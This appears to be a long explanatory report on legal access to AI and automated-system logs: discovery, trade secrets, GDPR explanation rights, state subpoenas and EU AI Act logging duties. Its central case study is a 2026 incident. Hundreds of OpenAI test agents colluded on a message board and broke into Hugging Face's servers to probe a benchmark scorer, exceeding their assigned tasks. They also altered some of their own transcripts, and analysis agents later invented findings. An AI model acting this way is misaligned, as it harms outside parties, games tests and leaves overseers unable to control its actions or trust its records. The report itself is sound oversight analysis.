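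Even if NHTSA became much stricter, public records requests would be an unreliable way to get a log. FOIA covers only records that a federal agency has, so it doesn't cover a log that never left the company. Other exemptions may also apply. In January 2026, a federal appeals court held that grand jury secrecy allowed the government to withhold nearly all the records that Volkswagen had provided under a grand jury subpoena during the investigation of its emissions fraud (Blutstein and Mulvey (2026), in *Court Opinions (2026)*). The same secrecy would apply to an AI company's logs, so prosecutors can obtain a complete record that the public never sees.

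### Trade secrets in a lawsuit

A company has a weaker position in discovery. In Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill (1979), the Supreme Court agreed that there is "no absolute privilege for trade secrets". A company that objects to producing a trade secret generally has to show that the information is secret and that disclosing it would cause harm. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and that they need it. The judge weighs the harm against the need and, if the need is real, usually orders disclosure under a protective order.

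These orders can keep a document even from the person who is suing. For source code, the parties often agree that the other side's expert will read it on a computer with no internet connection and print only a few pages. Experts could examine a language model's system prompt or chain of thought the same way, with little risk to the developer.

Under a protective order, a lawyer who finds a dangerous fault in a confidential log usually can't warn the next victim's lawyer, or even a regulator, unless the order allows it. If the case then settles, the fault can stay hidden from the people it endangers. Secrecy is harder to maintain at trial. The video played to the Benavides jury revealed more than the public can learn from almost any of Tesla's reports to NHTSA.

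### An Austrian credit score

The Austrian dispute began when a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are made without human involvement and have legal or similarly significant effects. CK won an order requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment of her credit, but the company gave her only limited explanations. The dispute over enforcing the order, described in Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, reached the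 EU Court of Justice.

In February 2025 the court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025)). Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It did not have to disclose the algorithm, and a complex formula would not have been enough, because most people could not use it to understand their result. The court suggested that a company might explain how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. For example, Dun & Bradstreet might have told CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years longer.

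Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse simply by claiming trade secrecy. When a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the secret to a court or supervisory authority, as the law firm Arthur Cox (2025) explains. The court or authority then decides how much the person may see. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”* also notes that the court or authority needs the secret to weigh the company's interests against the person's rights. Dun & Bradstreet could not do this impartially, and CK could hardly argue about the importance of information she had never seen. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* compares the arrangement to closed court proceedings. Because each case must be weighed individually, Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets defeat a request.

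CK was in a much stronger position than the Post, mainly because she was asking about a decision that affected her. If the care home were in the EU, its injured resident could try the same approach, because the software decided without human involvement that she needed no help, and the consequences for her were significant. The seller might reply that its product only assists the nurses. She could also request a copy of her personal data, which should include the readings from her bed.

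But the right covers only an explanation, which the company writes. Cruise's reports to NHTSA show how much a company can leave out of its own account. An authority can check the explanation against the underlying log only if somebody disputes it and the log still exists. The GDPR also doesn't protect the personal data of the dead, so if an accident kills the person with the strongest claim to an explanation, that person's right to one is lost.

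### Which parts of a log can be secret

Trade secret protection in the US and EU depends partly on how much commercial value information gains from secrecy and how carefully its owner guards it. Both vary greatly between parts of a log.

| Part of the log | Argument for secrecy | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamped action, such as "02:14, room 6, no action needed" | Thousands of entries could show a competitor how often the product fails | One entry records an event and hardly explains how the product works |
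| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | It may have taken months to refine, and a competitor could copy it in minutes | Some developers publish theirs, and users can sometimes get a model to repeat it |
| Raw chain of thought | Competitors could train their own models on it, and developers already hide it from customers | A single run would teach a competitor very little |

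A timestamped action should almost never qualify as a trade secret on its own. In the care home, the log line was on the customer's screen, so the seller could not plausibly call it secret. The system prompt is more likely to qualify, but it may also contain the instruction that caused the accident. An investigator would need the exact text, because a small difference in wording can change what a model does.

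The raw chain of thought is the strongest candidate for trade-secret protection. But its commercial value comes mostly from having a lot of it, and an accident investigator usually needs only one run or a few. The judge in the Post's case accepted that Tesla's collected data could be confidential even though drivers could see individual data points. The same distinction between a collection and its parts supports giving an investigator a single transcript, since disclosing it would do the developer little harm.

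A log can also contain other companies' secrets. If a bank's AI agent reads a confidential merger plan, the plan will be in the transcript, and the developer may have no right to publish it. It is sensible to redact the public version, but when the company chooses the redactions, as OpenAI did in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, someone independent needs to see the original to tell whether the redactions hide a secret or a mistake.

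### The property objection

Companies also object that forced disclosure takes their property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. The argument is strong against publication, because a trade secret is valuable when its owner can exclude others from it, and a published secret can't be made secret again.

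The Monsanto ruling also limits the argument. Monsanto had given the government safety data about its pesticides in order to sell them. The Court held that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had received under a legal guarantee of confidentiality. But Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow disclosure, because it knew the terms.

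Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, used the property argument in December 2025, when it sued to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of training data could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too vaguely. It had not shown, for instance, that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in an unusual way. The ruling was preliminary, and a company with a more specific claim might do better.

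A demand for a log after an accident would usually be harder to challenge than a demand for a summary of training data. The log is much more detailed, but any trade secrets in it stay protected if it goes to an investigator who must keep it confidential. US accident investigators and regulators already work under such rules, and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act imposes a similar duty on European authorities.

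A law requiring companies to publish complete logs would be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law under which the state could have published the ingredients of each cigarette brand, even though the tobacco companies knew the terms of selling there. Lawmakers can reduce the risk by limiting publication to what safety requires and by telling companies beforehand what will become public, as NHTSA does for all but three fields of its crash reports.

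## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: voluntary access and state subpoenas

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

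Hugging Face had records of what reached its own servers, but only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their chain of thought. OpenAI invited three researchers to its offices to read the transcripts. Meanwhile, several state attorneys general began seeking OpenAI's records by legal means. The researchers published their findings before OpenAI's response to the first state subpoena was due.

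| Date in 2026 | Invited researchers | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First visit, with about 285 transcripts | |
| 3 August | | Fifteen states ask OpenAI to preserve its records |
| 5–6 August | Second visit | |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with 1,196 transcripts | |
| 20 August | | Alabama issues a subpoena |
| 26 August | Report published | |
| 14 September | | OpenAI's deadline for answering Alabama |
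| Late September | | California serves a subpoena |
| 16 November | | California sues |

### The researchers' terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under a contract with METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening.

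OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It chose about 285 transcripts for the team by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. The team asked how OpenAI had assembled the set and reported that it was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days on site. For the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from nearly every agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, so the team had about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered the team's questions in some depth.

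The first selection of 285 transcripts was less than a quarter of those the team eventually examined. Similarly, Uber gave the NTSB's investigators in Tempe a summary, and they had to ask for the playback, but the NTSB could have forced Uber to comply. If OpenAI had not invited the researchers back, they would have had to write their report from the first selection.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The team could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. It also had to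 exclude similar behaviour during training since May, and a break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from their report. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' raw chain of thought. The researchers' private report to the company had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of those they could not quote. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used.

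The researchers handled the redactions sensibly, stating on the report's first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the researchers had at least seen the unredacted material.

METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. METR estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

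### Praise and future access

The three researchers called OpenAI "very forthcoming" and the exercise an excellent precedent. In a footnote, they explained that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

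Disclosing this was honest, but readers still cannot tell which passages would have been harsher, or which redactions the team would have resisted, if METR had not needed OpenAI's goodwill. The report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, so the effect on the findings was probably small. The effect could be larger with a less open company, because the researchers would have more to criticise and more reason to fear losing access.

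METR had described in an earlier post what an independent investigation after such an incident could cover. This investigation left out three of those topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. To answer those questions, investigators would need records of other incidents, training records and a chance to test the model itself. The team could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset.

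### What the chain of thought added

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI that the intrusion "was intended to steal an answer key". They based this claim on press reports, and it was a natural assumption about an agent that cheats on a test.

The transcripts suggest instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them.

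The damage to Hugging Face was the same either way, but the remedy depends on why the agents attacked. A company worried about stolen answers would guard them more closely, which would have done little here. The transcripts suggest that the problems were the impossible tasks, which made up 30% to 40% of the total by the benchmark creators' estimate, and the agents' willingness to help one another. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it, although their reasoning shows they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

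Hugging Face's server logs could not have shown any of this. Chain of thought is imperfect evidence, but in this case the agents' messages to one another support it.

### Checking the transcripts

Even with this much access, the researchers had an incomplete record. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct those times. They tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, and some ended early.

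To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. Based on this sample, it estimated that the transcripts captured slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so investigators need to check even a developer's own logs against other records.

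Hugging Face's records can serve as one such check, much as Volvo's recording modules did in Tempe. The company reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. It also published its own technical timeline, in which it counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. But like Volvo's data, a victim's records can confirm only what the victim's equipment recorded, so they can't confirm what an agent was thinking or what it did elsewhere.

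The amount of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. One person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65 years of full-time work.

The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an obviously malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. The researchers did not catch the model lying,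 but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

State investigators would face the same difficulty with any large set of agent transcripts. They would have to use someone else's model to read the transcripts or accept help from the company under investigation.

### The preservation letter

In a letter on the letterhead of the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about the intrusion, the unreleased model, any earlier break-ins by its agents, and its staff's concerns about testing. They also asked the company to stop running this kind of hacking evaluation and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers.

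The letter was a request. No statute obliges a company to comply with such a request, and the attorneys general did not cite one. The letter still has legal consequences because of the duty to preserve evidence. OpenAI arguably had reason to expect a claim or investigation as soon as it learned what its agents had done, and after 3 August it could hardly deny having reason to expect one. The letter warned that courts could impose sanctions if OpenAI lost the material and litigation followed. If somebody at the company deleted records afterwards, the letter would also be useful evidence of intent.

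The most important records were probably safe already, because OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, two weeks before the letter. But if a company deletes its logs after 30 days, a letter sent three weeks after an incident leaves little time to preserve them.

The 11 categories do not mention transcripts, chain of thought or a working copy of the model. Phrases such as "all materials relating in any way to" the intrusion are broad enough to cover all three. Naming them would still have been safer, because the engineers who manage storage may not think of a model as a document and could delete it, which would make it impossible to test.

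### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further and subpoenaed documents from OpenAI on 20 August. The state attorney general's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains 16 requests and gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer them.

The Alabama subpoena is based on section 8-19-9 of the Code of Alabama, part of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Most states have a law against misleading consumers and few have one on AI accidents, so attorneys general use consumer laws to investigate many kinds of corporate misconduct. They can issue a subpoena to find out whether a company has broken the law, without first proving that it has. To prove a violation, Alabama would have to connect the break-in at Hugging Face to deceptive or unfair treatment of consumers, for instance through what OpenAI had told them about its safety measures.

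The requests cover all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it, all materials about the unreleased model, and all documents about other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI must also name every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The subpoena allows OpenAI to withhold material only on the ground of legal privilege, which protects confidential advice from a lawyer, for example, and it makes no exception for trade secrets.

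Taken literally, "all materials" about a model include its training data, its code and every email that mentions it. No large company would hand that over in 25 days without objecting. Investigators often make broad requests, partly because they don't yet know what exists, and the two sides usually negotiate them down. The negotiation takes time, though, and gives the company a respectable reason to start with whatever is easiest to produce.

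If Alabama asked a court to enforce the subpoena, OpenAI could object that the requests are too broad. It might also dispute an Alabama court's authority over a company based in San Francisco, although having customers in the state would make that argument harder.

### Page images for agent transcripts

The subpoena defines a document as any record in any medium, which includes a transcript, but whoever wrote its delivery instructions was clearly thinking of letters, emails and spreadsheets.

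OpenAI must convert each document into letter-size page images that show how it would look in print. It must number every page and put no more than 1,000 images in a folder. It must also supply searchable text and a long list of details with the images, such as who received a blind copy of an email, when somebody last printed a file and when a meeting reminder was due. It must deliver everything on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive.

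Under these rules, 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each would become about four million page images in roughly 4,000 folders. Investigators could use the searchable text instead of reading the images. But Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the attack largely by tracing messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them, which would be very hard to do with numbered pages. The list of required details doesn't include the model version, the tool an agent called or the time of each action.

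OpenAI must also provide a key to all abbreviations. That is reasonable for a company's memos, but OpenAI's staff may not understand all the names and shorthand the agents made up. Until their third visit, the researchers thought one agent's name referred to a phase of the agents' work.

Other instructions suit the transcripts better. Databases must arrive in their original format, with everything needed to read them and with their functions intact. For recordings and "other less common but similar data types", OpenAI has to consult the attorney general's office before producing anything. The office can also agree to a different format for any document. If the transcripts are in a database, or if the two sides discuss the format, Alabama could get files that experts can use. But the instructions leave OpenAI to raise the matter, and an unhelpful company could follow the rules for ordinary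 documents and send the images.

The affidavit requirement fits less well. An OpenAI employee must swear that the records are authentic and that nothing in the company's possession has been falsified or altered by any means. No careful employee could swear that about these transcripts without adding an exception for what the agents did. The checksum that the subpoena requires for each file would reveal only changes made after OpenAI prepared the file for Alabama, not what an agent had done to the record in July.

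Requests for agent transcripts should ask for the original structured files, the model version, the time of each action, a list of known gaps and the server records needed to check them. Alabama would also need someone to explain the data, as OpenAI's nine researchers did for METR. It will at least learn the names of the people involved through the subpoena, and could then question them.

The emphasis on office documents makes some sense for a consumer protection case, however. An agent's transcript records what the agent did, but to prove that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, a state would mainly need to know what executives had been told, and that would be in their emails.

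### What came back

On 16 September, two days after Alabama's deadline, the state's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, told CBS News that her office "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". She didn't say how much was missing, and the subpoena asked for so much that a complete response would have been surprising. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reports that her office was in contact with OpenAI and wanted to establish what had happened before deciding on further legal action. Robertson was also running for attorney general, so she had a political reason to sound tough on an unpopular industry.

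California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. At the end of the month, he served an investigative subpoena covering "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, subpoena records when they investigate matters within their responsibility.

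Seven weeks later, Bonta sued. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. It alleges that the company answered the state's subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected security incidents in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

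This is one side's account in a lawsuit. Seven weeks is a short time to comply with a large subpoena, and OpenAI may have been planning to hand over more. But OpenAI had given three researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts in less than three weeks, so it can't easily argue that the material was too hard to find or copy.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. METR's team could not have established this, because looking for a wider pattern was outside its scope.

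### California's lawsuit

The suit rests on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. California says OpenAI broke it by assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state ask a court to stop something that harms the whole community. Governments have used it against polluters and opioid makers. California alleges that testing dangerous agents in an environment they can escape from is also a public nuisance.

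*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be $200,000, less than METR's team spent on computing. It could be enormous if the court counted each Californian whom OpenAI had misled.

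OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" one company. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is working on model misalignment, a problem it says every major AI lab faces. That may well be true, but it does not address the complaint about the subpoenas. OpenAI can point out that it has published its own findings and let outsiders examine the transcripts. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the lawsuit or any of the states' subpoenas.

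The lawsuit gives California a second way to get the transcripts, through discovery, although OpenAI would probably get a protective order for its trade secrets. Discovery can take a long time, as the Benavides case shows, but California already knows that the transcripts exist and that OpenAI has collected them in one place. The Benavides plaintiffs spent more than a year trying to establish the same about the files they wanted.

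Bonta also has some leverage that most attorneys general lack. In 2025 he approved OpenAI's restructuring under a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Delaware also approved the restructuring, and its justice department has served its own investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). These agreements are unusual, and an attorney general investigating another AI company may not have one.

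### Federal and private action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, is also conducting an inquiry. The FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. To investigate them, the agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but can also require written answers and reports. A company can petition the agency to narrow the demand.

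The FTC would have some advantages over Alabama. It has nationwide authority and employs technologists, and federal law bars it from publishing trade secrets, which weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding information. But its investigations are normally confidential, so the public may never learn what it obtained unless the agency sues or settles.

In September, members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Recipients don't have to answer such letters, although congressional committees can issue subpoenas if their members agree to.

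A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), has also sued OpenAI. It can compel OpenAI to produce records only through discovery, and getting a claim to that stage is harder for a nonprofit than for a state. To sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, for example, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, and to sue for public nuisance it generally must have suffered an injury different from the general public's. The attorney general doesn't have to meet either requirement. Hugging Face could probably meet both, but it may not want to sue OpenAI, since the two companies worked together to address the incident.

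### Why the invited researchers saw more

Risk is the most obvious reason for OpenAI to treat METR's voluntary access differently from state subpoenas. METR could not fine or sue OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report before publication. Anything OpenAI gives Alabama or California may become evidence against it. Its lawyers have a duty to review transcripts before handing them over, and they could hardly review a thousand quickly.

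OpenAI also stood to gain from the researchers, who could help it understand what had happened. A favourable assessment from independent experts is also very valuable to a company whose agents have just attacked another company. A company gains little from a state investigation except a chance to avoid a worse outcome.

The researchers had seven questions about an 18-day period, while Alabama wanted everything about the incident, every other intrusion and the names of employees who had complained, so even a cooperative company could answer the researchers much faster. The researchers also worked on OpenAI's premises, while a subpoena for documents normally means giving the state copies. OpenAI is reasonably concerned that raw chain of thought could leak from a government office or reach a competitor in later litigation. California law generally forbids officials to reveal what they learn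 from subpoenaed private records, except in the investigation or a court case, but a company may not want to rely on that.

Refusing has had very few consequences for OpenAI so far. A subpoena becomes a serious threat when a court is ready to enforce it. OpenAI doesn't need a permit to train or test models, so no state can suspend one, as the California DMV suspended Cruise's.

Some of these reasons justify delay or restrictions, but they do not justify sending blog posts to California. OpenAI could have offered the state's experts the same arrangement it gave METR, supervised reading on its premises with no copying allowed, while the lawyers argued about the rest.

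### What each could do with the records

The researchers used their access to correct the public's understanding of the motive, measure how many agents took part and show other AI companies what to watch for. They had no power to make OpenAI change anything, and they could not say whether its planned repairs would work because its safeguards were outside their scope.

The researchers also could not test California's central allegation, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped their testing environment. Nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Judging the allegation would require the earlier transcripts, the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring systems and the emails about those alerts. These are the records a company would be least likely to volunteer, and the states have asked for many of them.

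If the states had the evidence, they could put it before a judge, obtain fines and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models, and question the people responsible under oath. A false answer would also be riskier than it was with METR. OpenAI assured METR's team that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed no sign that they weren't, but an employee who swore falsely to Alabama could face prosecution. To make sense of 1,300 transcripts, though, the states would need experts like METR's and a budget for AI analysis that few attorneys general have.

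A state could also save time by obtaining the private report that the researchers gave OpenAI, which contains more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The report is far shorter than the transcripts, and the researchers have already explained what the excerpts mean. Alabama's request for all documents about the intrusion seems to cover the report, unless OpenAI can claim that it is privileged. The subpoena also requires OpenAI to keep supplying new material as it appears.

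This would probably work only once, because companies that expect a private report to end up with a prosecutor will want the researchers to put less in writing, or will hire them through a law firm to claim privilege. Some may stop inviting researchers. A rule like the one that keeps the NTSB's reports out of damages suits could protect the researchers' candour, but it would be fair to the states only if they could actually get the transcripts.

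## The EU AI Act: duties to keep logs and powers to demand them

Alabama and California are trying to get OpenAI's records under general laws on business practices and public nuisance, but the European Union has a law written for AI. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some companies to keep logs and lets public authorities demand them. Its logging rules cover high-risk systems, which do sensitive work such as screening job applicants. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to log ordinary use.

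### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, with technical standards late and many national authorities not yet in place, lawmakers postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Guides written before then give the old date.

| Articles | Subject | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 19, 21, 26 | Logging, retention and access for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
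| 73, 74 | Incident reports on high-risk systems; national authorities' access | 2 August 2026, but with little effect on high-risk systems before December 2027 |
| 75a to 75d | The AI Office's powers over certain AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 55 | Incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025; two years later for models already on the market |
| 91, 92, 101 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, and fines | 2 August 2026 |
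| 78 | Confidentiality | 2 August 2025 |

It is unclear when Articles 73 and 74 take effect, but the better reading is that nobody has to report incidents under Article 73 yet. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains both articles, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the start date. But only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. If the reporting duty already applied, a company could have to report incidents now and then be able to stop in December 2027, which would be odd.

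The European Commission's guidance doesn't settle the question. It was due by August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, with a reporting template, and took comments until November. Before the Omnibus, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December.

The exemption in Article 111 could matter for years. If a company starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version without following the logging rules. Most software changes often enough to lose the exemption eventually, but the company will have an incentive to describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they have changed.

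### What the log must contain and how long it must last

Once the rules apply, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people detect risks and unplanned changes to the system, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor it. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result.

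For every other use, the provider must work out which events are relevant. A recruitment agent might record "candidate 318 rejected", the time and the model version, and its provider could argue that this is enough for monitoring. An authority could reply that such a log would hardly reveal a risk of discrimination. The article does not mention tool calls or the chain of thought.

The provider must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. If a provider deletes recruitment logs after six months, someone could argue that this was too soon for the system's purpose, because an employer might have to compare a year's hiring decisions to notice that the system rejects too many older applicants.

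### Logs "under their control"

Both companies have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (springlex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). The same limit applies when an authority asks a provider for access.

The limit is reasonable in a simple case. If an employer runs recruitment software on its own servers, the seller can't keep logs it never receives, but the employer has them and must keep them. When only two companies are involved, one of them will usually control the logs.

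An agent's records are often spread across more companies. Suppose the seller rents its language model from an AI company and the agent uses an outside service to check applicants' qualifications. Neither supplier is the provider or deployer of the recruitment system, so these articles don't require either to keep its records for six months. The seller might also have an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning that only the AI company can decrypt, in which case it would control the file but be unable to read it.

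The Act does not define control. Many US courts consider a party to control a document if the party has a legal right to obtain it from someone else. If EU courts took a similar view, the seller would be responsible for any records its contract entitled it to retrieve. If control meant possession, a company could avoid the duty by having someone else store its logs. That is a strong reason to prefer the broader reading, although that reading could discourage sellers from negotiating a right to the records.

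Article 25 partly solves this problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This contract could require the AI company to keep prompts and readable reasoning for six months. However, the article doesn't specifically require the contract to cover logs, and a small software company may lack the bargaining power to insist on including them.

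### Reporting a serious incident

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it finds that the system probably caused the harm. The Act also sets a final deadline, which runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident.

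The table compares these deadlines with those for general-purpose models under the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments published in July 2025.

| Type of incident | High-risk system, Article 73 | General-purpose model, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
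| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days | 15 days |

If the provider needs more time, it can file an incomplete report and finish it later. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

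After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. This rule protects evidence that logs can't replace, because investigators may need to run the same version of the system again. The rule covers changes made as part of the provider's investigation, but a routine update by engineers who haven't heard about the incident could damage the evidence just as much. The article also doesn't tell the provider to preserve its logs, so the authority has to rely on the six-month retention rule or request the logs quickly.

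Article 73 requires providers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights law, because device law has its own reporting system for injuries. If the care home's monitor counted as a medical device, its seller would probably have to report the missed alarm under device law instead.

### What a national authority can demand

A market surveillance authority checks whether products on sale in its country comply with EU law. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, it can make a reasoned request to the provider for a high-risk system's logs. It can do this without a judge's approval and without waiting for an accident. The article sets no deadline for the provider's answer, so the authority has to set one itself.

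Article 21 applies to providers, but deployers must cooperate with the authorities too. The EU's general market surveillance law, Regulation 2019/1020, also lets authorities require relevant data from the companies involved, inspect their premises without notice, and obtain and reverse-engineer products. The AI Act extends these powers to AI systems and their deployers. Authorities can use them now to enforce the rules that already apply, such as the ban on certain manipulative systems.

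The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used for training, validation and testing, and lets them do some of their work remotely. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. This restriction may matter less than it seems for systems based on language models, because the source code shows how the software calls the model and handles its answers, but the model's behaviour comes mainly from training. An investigator trying to find out why an agent rejected someone would usually learn more from the transcript and from running the same model again.

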